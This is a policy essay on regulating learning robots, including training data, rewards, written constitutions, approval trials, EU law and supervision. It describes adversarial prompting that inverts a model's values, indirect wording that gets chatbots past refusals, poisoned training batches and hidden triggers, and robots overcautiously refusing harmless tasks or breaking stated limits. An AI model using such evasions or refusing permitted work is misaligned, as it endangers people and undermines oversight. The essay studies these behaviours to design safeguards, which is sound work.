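Research on detection dogs suggests that a robot's teachers should be tested for bias as well as skill. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit and colleagues led handlers to believe that target scents might be present in a church, then sent 18 dog-and-handler teams through it. The church contained no drugs or explosives, but handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches. The experiment could not show whether the dogs were responding to their handlers' cues or the handlers were calling alerts that never happened.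 Either error would enter a robot's training data as a label, so the distinction hardly matters for a robot.

Teachers have to know which of their actions the robot learns from. Vecellio Segate and Daly point out that people assume a robot will register their intervention as a correction, when the robot may treat it as noise. If a guard drags the patrol robot away from a fallen worker, the system might record a correction, a disturbance to its balance or nothing.

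> Only people on the maker's register of teachers may record or select demonstrations, label outcomes, or correct a robot in a way that changes its policy. To join, a person must pass a practical test on the task, the site's safety rules and which actions the robot treats as corrections. Registration lapses after 12 months. Every example must carry its teacher's identifier, and each month a second registered teacher must relabel 5 per cent of examples without seeing the first label. If the two labels differ on more than one in ten of the relabelled examples, the maker must not train on that month's data until it has resolved the cause.

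The thresholds are illustrative. Experienced teachers will disagree more often about tasks that have no single right answer. The clause also excludes members of the public, who might have shown the robot situations that staff never thought of. A maker can still use their recordings if a registered teacher reviews and adopts them, so that a named person is responsible for each one.

### Who may set or change the reward

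The patrol robot's threshold for flagging somebody is c/(1 + c + m), where c is the penalty for each wrong flag and m is the penalty for each missed thief. With c = 9 and m = 8, the threshold was 50 per cent. Suppose thieves strip a kilometre of cable and the site manager, under pressure, has m raised to 40. The threshold falls to 9/50, or 18 per cent. A guard will now stop people just above the new threshold, about four in five of whom are innocent even if the robot's estimates are accurate.

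A burden shifted from the rail company to people walking through its yard because one person changed one number, not because an engineer made a mistake or new data came in. Someone who represents the people in the yard should therefore have a say.

Article 10 of the AI Act hardly covers the choice of reward, since a reward isn't a data set. Annex IV is more relevant. It requires the technical file for a high-risk system to state what the system is "designed to optimise for". An inspector can therefore read the stated goal, but the requirement doesn't specify who may change it.

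Outside approval for every adjustment would stop development, because engineers may try dozens of rewards in simulation in a week. It is enough to control the reward behind a version that leaves the laboratory:

> For each released policy, the maker must list every reward term, with its weight, its purpose and the person who approved it. Before releasing a policy trained with a changed reward, the maker must run the old and new policies through the same test scenes and report wrong flags per 1,000 people, missed targets and the closest approach to a person. A named safety officer with no sales or production targets and a representative of the people who work at the site must both approve the change in writing.

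For other robots, the maker would replace wrong flags with the harm most likely in each robot's job. If another AI model judges the robot's attempts, or if software derives the score from video, the reward is also a product of training, so its data and versions need the same records as the robot's.

### Goals written in sentences

A numerical reward can't easily express "be careful around people who look unwell". Turing pointed out in 1950 that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments learns no more than those signals can carry, so the teacher needs another channel, such as language. In 2009, roboticists still dismissed building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into robots because nobody knew how to program English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and argue that large language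 models have removed the obstacle.

A maker can use a written code in two ways. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of principles, and developers train it on the results in place of human judgements. The maker can instead put the code in the prompt, the text that the model receives before each request, without changing the model. The robot constitutions of Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind work this second way. A rule-writer should know which method a maker uses, because whoever controls the prompt can quickly delete a code stored there. Auditors should treat the prompt as part of the policy version.

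The researchers had AI models write most of the rules. They began with ordinary images of homes and offices from robots' and people's cameras. One model suggested an edit that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator drew it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene and a rule to prevent the bad ones, for example never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Software merged the rules, leaving out those that repeated or conflicted with others. Finally, a model invented situations in which each rule failed and amended the rule to cover them.

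To score the results, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, which draws on such images, on reports of injuries from about 100 American hospitals and on dilemmas from science fiction. The model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation, and the score is how often it agrees with human raters. In a second, "adversary" mode, the prompt tells the model to swap its ideas of good and bad while still obeying any constitution it has. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

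| Code in the prompt | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A short "good person" code, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules derived from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules derived from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline gain from 58.6 to 84.3 per cent comes almost entirely from the adversary mode. Under normal conditions, a model with the best long code scored about four points higher than a model with no code, and the short "good person" code did slightly better. The comparison is also a little unfair to the model without a code. Researchers asked it whether the instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than the question they asked the others, whether the instruction violated their rules.

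Long codes seem to improve robustness. "Do what a good person would do" relies on the model's own idea of good, which an attacker may have corrupted, whereas "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing when the model is corrupted. But the winning code is about 298,000 characters, as long as a short novel, and no safety committee will review that properly. The 32-rule version is about 12,500 characters and scores two points less, a difference that is probably within the margin of error after a search through 339 codes. Longer codes also did not always score better, as ten rounds of automatic amendment lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent.

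Microsoft intends to use its code of conduct in training. The 37-page draft, published on 14 September 2026, applies to the company's AI models in general (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company planned to revise it towards the end of 2026 and use the revision to guide models from 2027 on. Microsoft asked the public, among other things, where the language is "too loose to evaluate". Anyone drafting a code for robots should ask the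 same question. For example, "respect people's space" is too loose and could be replaced with "stay two metres from anyone lying on the ground unless a supervisor orders otherwise".

A robot may judge a rule correctly and still break it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence of this. The researchers gave leading models of 2025 written descriptions of accidents, and the three strongest identified the likely type of injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then gave models a physical limit in words, such as a ban on lifting anything above 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to permitted objects in a picture. The models broke the limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

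Sermanet and colleagues concede that no constitution can guarantee the intended result, and they write that people must review each one before use. In their live trials, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. A rule also can't help a robot that lacks the relevant facts. If someone tells the robot to deliver a cake but the box holds a bomb, a ban on harming people won't stop the delivery unless the robot can detect the bomb.

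The best answer to the sceptic is that the same experiments by Jindal and colleagues show training can bring behaviour closer to a written rule. They used 200 pairs of a written limit and a picture to train a Gemini robotics model to list the objects, check each one against the limit and only then answer. They then trained it further, penalising every violation. The resulting model broke the limits less often than any of the leading models. The experiments don't show how widely this result applies, because the training and test pictures were made the same way and the model only pointed at objects.

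Newer models do better. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report large gains in following safety instructions. They also describe a humanoid robot that the model stopped when a person came near and restarted once the area was clear. Parada describes Google DeepMind's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which also measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *ARC*, a governance proposal from September 2026, accepts this benchmark as necessary but adds two layers of control. Google DeepMind's earlier design in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also relied on several layers, combining reasoning about safety with separate collision-avoidance systems that don't depend on how the model interprets a rule.

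A written code is worth having, mainly because testers can use it to decide what counts as a failure. A maker can't prove that a robot behaves safely by presenting the code, because the code shows only what the maker wanted the robot to learn.

### Which skills nobody may teach

A rule in a code may not be followed, so some skills are better kept out of the robot altogether. A ban could cover the training data (no recordings of people being hurt), the goal of the training, or what the finished robot can do.

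A ban on training data showing dangerous scenes would be the easiest rule to check, but it would backfire. The ASIMOV training sets consist largely of such scenes, because a model needs examples of danger to learn to avoid it. The insecure-code experiments also suggest that the purpose attached to an example affects what a model learns from it. The rule should therefore allow a recording of an assault to be used as a labelled example of what to avoid, but forbid anyone to train the robot to imitate it.

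Banning an ability outright is harder than it sounds. A robot that can push open a gate has all the movements it needs to push a person, and no training rule can remove one and keep the other. The clause has to describe an act towards a person and then test for it:

Nobody, including an owner who retrains the robot, may use demonstrations, rewards or any other means to train a policy to strike, push, trip, pin or chase a person, or to block or delay a stop command. Recordings of these acts may be used in training only if they are labelled as behaviour to avoid. Before each release, testers must order the robot at least 300 times to commit these acts against dummies fitted with sensors, and half of the orders must be worded without naming the harm. The version fails if the robot completes any of the acts.

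The indirect wording matters because the chatbots in earlier tests rejected a crime when it was named but accepted it when it was described. If the robot passes all 300 trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on orders of that kind is below about 1 per cent (roughly three divided by the number of trials). To show a rate below 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and most of those would have to be simulated. Neither figure applies to an attacker who searches for a wording that works.

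The list must suit the job. A care robot that lifts patients has to hold people firmly, sometimes while they struggle, so its clause would permit holding within force limits and with a carer present. But each such exception also teaches the robot a skill that a dishonest owner could misuse.

### Who checks

The maker's staff can check compliance most cheaply and know where to look, but they want to ship the product. A regulator is independent but usually short of people who can read a training log. Paid outside auditors have the skills but may hesitate to fail a regular client.

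The standards Robot Today describes divide the work differently. China's system grades a robot's intelligence on five levels, and the grade stays with the machine. North American standards assess the robot together with its task and workplace, so the installer needs an assessment for each new use. Neither the maker nor the rail company could check training alone, because the maker holds the records and the rail company knows the site, including that its night shift wears yellow vests. It seems best to have an outside auditor examine the maker's records and to make the buyer confirm in writing that the training data match the site.

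*Florida v. Harris* adds the useful safeguard that people affected by a certificate must be able to challenge the tests behind it. A track worker injured by the robot should be able to have an expert examine the training records, under a confidentiality order if they contain trade secrets.

> The auditor must have done no other paid work for the maker in the past three years. Once a year, and within 30 days of any serious injury, the auditor must draw 50 training batches at random and trace each one to its source, its teachers and the robots that use it. The auditor must also rerun the final training stage of one policy, using only the records, and compare the retrained policy's test results with those of the released version. If the auditor cannot trace a batch, the maker must release no further policy trained on it. The regulator must receive the full report.

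The retraining exercise costs little for a walking policy that trains on one gaming graphics card. The copies will not match exactly, because training involves chance, but a large difference in test results would suggest that the records are incomplete. The sample of 50 is a compromise. If 5 per cent of the maker's batches are untraceable, the auditor has a 92 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. If only 1 per cent are, the chance is about 40 per cent, so a regulator who fears a single poisoned batch should order a check of every batch in the final stage of training.

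## Approving a learning robot and controlling later changes

Even with complete training records, someone must decide whether the patrol robot may start work. The approval has to define the robot's task and operating area, set a tolerable rate of harm, and be based on enough trials to show that the robot stays below that rate. It also has to specify which later changes need a new approval, because a maker can replace the policy of a whole fleet overnight.

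### Defining the job and the tolerable rate of harm

Testers can count harms per encounter only if they agree on what an encounter is. Suppose the robot is approved to walk the fenced yard between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., at up to 1.5 metres per second, and to flag people to a guard. An encounter is any time a person comes within five metres of the robot, and a harm is any contact that hurts the person. The approval doesn't cover daytime work or the station platform next door, so testers don't have to test the robot in those conditions, and no one may use it in them.

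Suppose a robot causes harm at the limit of one in 10,000 encounters. With 50 encounters a night on 300 nights a year, it has 15,000 encounters a year and would hurt somebody about three times in two years. A fleet of 200 would hurt about 300 people a year. A regulator might accept that many bruised shins but probably not that many broken legs, so serious injuries need a separate and much lower limit.

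The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury, and requires makers to estimate both. It sets no numerical limit on tolerable risk, so the maker chooses one unless a regulator or a buyer insists on a particular limit.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot harms somebody in a share p of encounters. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95 per cent upper bound on p, testers find the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would make a harmless run even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

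To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, including the time to reset the scene, the trials take 1,000 hours on one robot, or 100 hours on each of ten robots. A maker could manage that once, but if it releases ten updates a year and tests each one afresh, it needs 300,000 trials and 10,000 robot-hours a year.

A robot whose true rate of harm is one in 100,000 trials, ten times better than required, still has about a 26 per cent chance of failing this test by causing at least one harm in 30,000 trials. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Testers should choose the plan before they start.

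An unsafe robot can also pass the test by chance. One whose rate of harming people is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of finishing the test without harming anyone. If a maker submits 20 slightly different versions, all with that same rate of harm, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The approval body should therefore see every attempt, including the failed ones.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Independence fails if testers stage 100 scenes and repeat each one 300 times. A robot that copes with a scene once will probably cope with it again, so a repeat provides far less evidence than a new scene. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats and r is the correlation between them. With 300 repeats and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000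 trials are equivalent to about 970 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 320.

Trials can also resemble real use on average and still include too few dangerous situations. If 5 per cent of the yard's encounters happen in fog, a representative set of 30,000 trials includes 1,500 in fog. If all 1,500 go well, testers can conclude only that the failure rate in fog is below one in 500. They should run extra trials in the conditions where they expect trouble and report those results separately.

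Trials alone can't show that serious injuries are rare enough. At one serious injury in 10 million encounters, the fleet of 200 would cause one about every three years. Showing by trial that the rate is that low would take 30 million encounters without a serious injury, which no maker will stage. Approval therefore has to rely mainly on limits outside the policy, such as a cap on speed and weight that makes a broken leg unlikely whatever the policy does. Engineers can check those limits by running the robot into a dummy fitted with sensors.

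### What simulation can and cannot replace

Simulation makes large numbers of tests practical. With 4,096 simulated yards running at once, as in some of the training projects, testers can run 30,000 encounters in eight batches. The 3/n bound then applies to a simulated robot among simulated people. Its relevance to the real yard depends on how well the simulator matches that yard.

The simulator probably matches reality well enough for balance on known ground, since walking policies have moved from simulation to real robots without further training. The match is much worse for people, because the simulator can't show how a frightened trespasser runs or how hard a worn rubber foot presses on an ankle unless somebody has measured these things and put them in. A policy may also have learned to exploit errors in the simulator it was trained in, so the approval body should require a different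 one for the tests.

Simulated tests are useful for finding possible failures, but passing them is weak evidence that a robot is safe. Testers can use simulation to search millions of combinations of light, layout and movement for the worst scenes, then stage those scenes with the real robot. They can also run several hundred scenes both in simulation and with the real robot, and compare how close the robot came to each person. If the distances differ a lot, the simulated trials shouldn't count towards the approval.

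### Only frozen policies

The simplest rule for later changes is to approve one frozen policy and treat any new version as a new robot. An inspector can check compliance by comparing the installed file with the approved one, provided the rule also covers any memory that changes the robot's behaviour.

The rule is expensive to follow, though, and that can make robots less safe. A maker that has to repeat 30,000 trials for each update will save up its fixes. If it discovers in March that the robot passes too close to people in wheelchairs, the repair may wait until the autumn release. Such a rule needs an emergency procedure that lets the maker withdraw a skill or lower the speed cap immediately, since neither change should add much risk.

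### A change control plan

Medical regulators had the same problem with software that improves as it gets more data. Their answer is a change control plan, approved in advance, that lists the changes a maker may make and the tests each change must pass. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The maker can then introduce each listed change without a new application. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), its account of the guidance's December 2024 version, that this may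 particularly help devices designed to evolve over time.

The plan for the patrol robot might list retraining the flagging network on new footage from the same yard. Raising the robot's speed, adding an arm or using it in a yard with a public footpath would not be on the list and would need a new approval.

A plan can also save most of the 300,000 trials, because testers can reuse old results. Suppose they replay recorded encounters to the old and new policies, and the two choose noticeably different movements in 1 per cent of the encounters. A fresh set of 30,000 encounters would then contain about 300 where the policies differ. Testers can stage those 300 and carry over the old results for the other 29,700. If all 300 go well, the bound stays at one in 10,000. Ten such updates a year would take about 3,000 trials.

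This works only if the replay finds the encounters that changed. Software that reads X-rays can be rerun on stored images because its answers don't alter them, but a robot's first step changes what its camera sees next. A small difference during replay can therefore grow into a large one in the yard. Replay also misses behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger absent from the recordings. A retrained walking policy probably moves the robot a little differently in every encounter, in which case no earlier results can be carried over and the maker needs all 30,000 trials.

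The maker may install a new policy without fresh approval only if the approved plan lists the change and the robot keeps the same task, site, weight and speed cap. Before release, the maker must run both the old and new policies on at least 100,000 recorded encounters. It must then stage encounters in which the two policies' paths differ by more than 20 centimetres, as many as a fresh set of 30,000 would contain. If the paths differ by that much in more than 5 per cent of encounters, or any staged trial ends in harm, the maker must apply for approval. For the first 30 nights, no more than ten robots may run the new version, and the maker must be able to restore the old one within an hour.

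Ten robots that each have 50 encounters a night will have 15,000 in 30 nights. A month without a failure would by itself be evidence that the failure rate under real conditions is below one in 5,000. But this makes the people in the yard test subjects, so it should come only after the staged trials.

The FDA's model also depends on a regulator reading the plan before the device goes on sale. Many robot makers assess their own products, and a plan approved only by the maker that wrote it gives the public little protection.

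### In-service learning inside fixed limits

The most permissive of the three rules lets the policy keep changing while the robot works. Software that the learning process can't alter caps the robot's speed, keeps it in the yard and stops it when someone is too close. The approval body tests and approves those limits, and examines how the system learns.

Testing individual versions of a policy makes little sense when the policy changes often. If 200 robots share a policy that changes every night, each version has about 10,000 encounters before the next one replaces it. No failures in those encounters would put that version's failure rate below about one in 3,300, but by then the version is no longer in use.

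The rule works better for some kinds of harm than for others. A speed cap holds regardless of what the robot learns, but no comparable limit stops it from learning to flag people in hoods, because flagging is permitted and the harm comes from flagging the wrong person. It seems reasonable to allow in-service learning for things like foothold and route timing, as long as the fixed limits contain the worst result, and to require a change control plan for anything that affects how the robot treats people.

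### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. (It first appeared with the date 14 January, which a corrigendum changed, as IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, explains.) It doesn't require makers to freeze a policy. Its rules for "self-evolving behaviour", the Regulation's term for behaviour that develops through machine learning, come closest to in-service learning inside fixed limits. Annex III contains the main duties, some of which cover all control systems:

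| Duty in Annex III | What it could mean for the patrol robot |
|---|---|
| The risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, as an intended evolution of the behaviour | The maker assesses what the robot might learn in the yard as well as what it does on delivery |
| The control system must not cause actions beyond the defined task and movement space | The robot can't learn to follow a trespasser into the street |
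| The design must prevent changes to settings or rules, including during a learning phase, that could lead to a hazardous situation | Learning can't raise the speed cap |
| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | Staff can override or restore the policy during a shift |
| Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, with storage for one year | The maker can reconstruct why the robot did or didn't stop |
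| A log must cover interventions and uploaded versions of safety software for five years after the upload | An inspector can find out which version ran on a given night |

The data and the log required by the last two duties exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured track worker would need another legal basis to see them.

The Regulation is weaker on later changes. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the responsibilities of a manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment. But a change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and addressing this must require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

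Suppose the rail company retrains the robot and it now passes people at half a metre instead of two. This increases a risk the maker never planned for, but the retraining may not count as a substantial modification if nobody concludes that the robot needs a new protective device. If the maker plans the same change and ships it as an update, it does not count as one, although the maker must still keep its production in line with the safety requirements as the design changes. Hobbyists who modify their own robots for their own use are exempt even when the modification is substantial.

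### Third-party assessment and the dispute over frozen policies

Most makers of machinery may assess their own products. Under Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, they may not do so for safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", or for machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organisation designated to assess products, must either examine a sample design, approve the maker's quality system or check each unit.

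For machines with built-in systems, the requirement covers only the systems that ensure safety functions. If a trained network detects people and stops the patrol robot, the notified body examines that network. If an ordinary laser scanner stops the robot and the trained policy only chooses the path, the maker can probably do its own assessment of the policy. This gives makers a useful incentive to keep learned software out of the emergency functions, but the policy that decides how close the robot walks to people may get no outside check.

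It is harder to determine whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving". According to a trade article by Cristal Standards (2025), the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term, and AI practitioners and legal experts disagree about what it covers.

The wording favours a narrow reading. A frozen policy has stopped evolving by the time of sale, and a machine doesn't change itself when engineers install a new version. Annex III also refers to an "intended evolution" foreseeable at the time of sale, which suggests that the evolution happens afterwards.

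Annex I, however, refers to machine learning without saying when the learning has to take place. The Regulation's purpose also supports a broad reading. One of its grounds for requiring third-party assessment for a category of machinery is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technology. An inspector can't predict a network's behaviour from its parameters any better when the network is frozen than when it is still learning. The narrow reading would also let a maker avoid assessment by a notified body by switching off learning on the day of sale, even if it sent out a newly trained version every week.

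The narrow reading seems more natural for a court to adopt, but the broad reading seems to be the better rule. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a maker whose frozen network ensures a safety function would be prudent to go to a notified body. A robot with frozen parameters and a growing memory should count as self-evolving on either reading, because its behaviour changes with experience.

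Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. A frozen policy that doesn't need assessment by a notified body might therefore also avoid the high-risk requirements. *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, an article from the IoT M2M Council, a trade group for connected devices, likewise treats self-evolving systems as the deciding issue in the new machinery rules.

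### Articles 15 and 43 of the AI Act

Two articles of the AI Act deal with systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 15 requires makers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs ("feedback loops"). Suppose thefts are equally common at the yard's north and south gates, but the robot spends 80 per cent of its time at the north gate. About 80 per cent of the thieves it finds will be there. If the maker trains the next policy on those finds, the data will seem to justify favouring the north gate, however long the robot collects them. A simple remedy is to assign a tenth of the patrols at random and use those to estimate where thefts happen.

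Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the maker determined at the first assessment and described in the technical file. The file must also explain the technical solutions that keep the system compliant as it changes. This exemption is the closest EU counterpart to the FDA's plan.

Neither article applies directly to the patrol robot as a machine, because the Act's high-risk requirements will apply to machinery only through the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's 2026 amendments give the Commission until 2 August 2028 to reflect in that regulation the section of the Act that contains Article 15, along with the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The amendments do not require the Commission to do the same for Article 43.

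The rule on feedback loops should therefore reach robots, while the rule on planned changes may not. The duty to describe planned changes in the technical file could still carry over, because it belongs to the same section as Article 15. Without Article 43, however, the Machinery Regulation's own definition decides what follows from a change, and that definition exempts anything the manufacturer "foreseen or planned", with no mention of an earlier assessment. The Commission should close this gap by exempting only changes that the technical file described, with their tests, at the first assessment. If the definition itself stands in the way, that would take new legislation. (If the rail company adds remote face recognition to identify trespassers, both articles apply directly to that function from 2 December 2027.)

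The change that took machinery out of the Act's direct reach came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology industry's association, DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the end of double assessment and estimated that a typical smaller company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI now does what mechanical safeguards used to do, so workers can die if it fails.

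The industry has a point about duplication, though the €600,000 is an interested party's upper figure. The move itself doesn't lengthen the wait, since the high-risk rules for other regulated products start on the same day in August 2028. The workers' side is right to worry about what the new requirements will contain. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that their effect will depend on the precise text the Commission adopts.

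### What the robot standards leave out

Makers usually show that they meet general legal duties by following technical standards. A machine that complies with a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until such standards exist, makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also consider the state of science and technology. Current standards offer limited help for learning robots.

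The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the industrial-robot standard, lists seven main changes, including cybersecurity, clearer functional-safety requirements and a method for measuring the maximum force a robot arm can exert (ISO, 2025). Neither these changes nor any heading in the table of contents concerns learning. The standard can still help with the fixed limits around a learned policy, because it has clauses on monitoring speed, limiting stopping distance and restricting motion by software. It does not help an approval body decide how many trials a retrained policy needs.

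The standard also assumes a workplace closed to the public, where the people present are working adults. ISO excludes law enforcement and military uses from both part 1, on the robot itself, and part 2, on its installation. A police force that cites ISO 10218 compliance to show that its robot is safe on the street is relying on a standard not written for that use.

An older technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), comes closer to the subject. It deals with including machine learning in the risk assessment of machinery, but covers only learning designed to act within specific limits, not learning that can go beyond them with unpredictable effects. It also excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors, which are the systems most likely to need assessment by a notified body under the Machinery Regulation.

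ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that have to balance, including four-legged ones. BSI, the British standards body, noted in its case for the project that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. By June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft. It is also planned as a European standard, according to *Robotics*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The scope published by ISO mentions stability, uneven ground and foreseeable misuse, but not learning. But ISO's robotics committee has a working group on data sets for humanoid robots, so standards on training data may follow.

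Ordinary control is also harder to separate from safety functions in balancing robots. A factory arm can usually cut its power and stay where it is, but a four-legged robot that does so may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing or lower itself to the ground, and a trained policy may control both. That policy then arguably ensures a safety function, so a notified body would have to assess it if it also counts as self-evolving. A standard for balancing robots could at least settle whether the policy ensures a safety function, by stating when a balance controller is part of the stop function.

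The draft applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A fenced rail yard seems to qualify, but the patrol robot's job is to find people who have entered without permission. Its approval trials need actors who climb the fence, run, hide between wagons or lie injured beside the track, whether or not the final standard requires them.

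## Supervising robots at work and assigning liability

An approved robot will eventually meet a situation that its trials didn't cover, however thorough they were. A supervisor, who is responsible for watching the robot and can correct or stop it, is supposed to deal with such situations. Almost any owner can name a supervisor, but that person's ability to prevent an injury depends on what they see, how busy they are and what happens to them if they refuse to let the robot keep working.

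### What a supervisor needs

Suppose the patrol robot requests permission from a supervisor in a control room to follow somebody between two rows of wagons. The supervisor has to understand the request and the camera footage, and needs time to look before the robot goes ahead. They must also be free to refuse, so the company can't count refusals against them. If they approve and the robot then heads for a fallen worker, the stop command has to work. Afterwards, an investigator must be able to find out what the supervisor saw and did by checking logs that neither the robot nor its owner can rewrite.

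Giving robot supervisors good information is difficult. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying robot operators' attention, cites findings that poor interfaces raise operators' workload and draw their attention to the wrong things. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine get a "complete and accurate view" of its operation and movement, and alerts about danger. It also prohibits overloading the operator with information. A wall of 12 live videos might provide a complete view but overload the operator.

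### Approving, watching and setting limits

The strictest form of supervision requires the robot to get the supervisor's approval before each action. This suits decisions that are rare, slow and serious. If the requests come too often, the supervisor stops reading them.

The supervisor can instead let the robot act and intervene when necessary. Suppose the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and press stop, and the network adds 0.3 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers about 3.5 metres before it starts to brake, so anyone closer than that depends on its automatic stop. People are also bad at watching for long periods, and *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves them with monitoring, the job they are worst at.

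The third form is to set limits in advance, such as the area, the speed and the skills the robot may use that night, and have software enforce them. The limits still hold when the supervisor is tired, but they can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw. (Governments argue about the same three forms in the debate on human control over weapons.)

The Machinery Regulation combines the last two. It describes supervision as "remote non permanent surveillance" and requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. Through the supervisory function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see where it is moving. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, and it can't operate if the supervisory function is off. This seems a sensible division of work, but it relies on the robot to alert the supervisor,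 and a robot that mistakes a kneeling worker for a pile of sacks won't send an alert.

### Twelve robots and one supervisor

If one person supervises twelve patrol robots that each need five decisions an hour, and a proper decision takes 90 seconds, the supervisor gets 60 requests an hour, which take 90 minutes to answer properly. To keep up, they can spend at most a minute on each request, with no breaks. They will probably approve almost everything at a glance, while the company's records show a human decision behind every action.

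Each robot needs 7.5 minutes an hour. If the owner plans for a workload of 60 per cent, or 36 minutes, one person can serve four robots. A fifth would bring the total to 37.5 minutes. The rest of the hour isn't idle time, because requests bunch together:

| Robots | Work per hour | Share of the supervisor's time | Average wait before the supervisor looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 minutes | 50% | 45 seconds |
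| 5 | 37.5 minutes | 62.5% | 75 seconds |
| 7 | 52.5 minutes | 87.5% | just over 5 minutes |
| 12 | 90 minutes | 150% | grows all shift |

These waits are calculated by assuming that requests arrive at random and that robots keep making them at the same rate while they wait. Even with four robots, half the requests arrive while the supervisor is busy, so each robot needs something safe to do while it waits.

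The company could hire three supervisors. It could also set limits in advance that would settle four out of five requests, leaving 12 an hour for the whole fleet, or 18 minutes of work. But the remaining requests would probably be the difficult ones. If they take three minutes each, the supervisor is again busy 60 per cent of the time.

Published ratios of robots to supervisors look more generous. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates an operator's workload by multiplying the number of robots by the time spent on interventions and dividing by the time the robots run on their own. For ten robot arms, this gives 8.5 to 30.8 per cent, depending on the task. The estimate extrapolates from a single robot, and the paper says that these averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once. In *HELP* (2026), two people typically supervise twelve learning robots. One stays on the floor to watch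 the robots and reset the scenes, and the other's only job is to take over by remote control. This division of roles is worth copying, but the ratio comes from training robots to handle objects, where a delay rarely hurts anyone. A rule should therefore limit an operator's workload, and that limit should determine the number of robots.

### Do supervisors catch the robot's mistakes?

Even supervisors with enough time tend to accept a machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Supervisors who approve each action are mainly at risk of errors of commission, while those who wait for alerts are mainly at risk of errors of omission.

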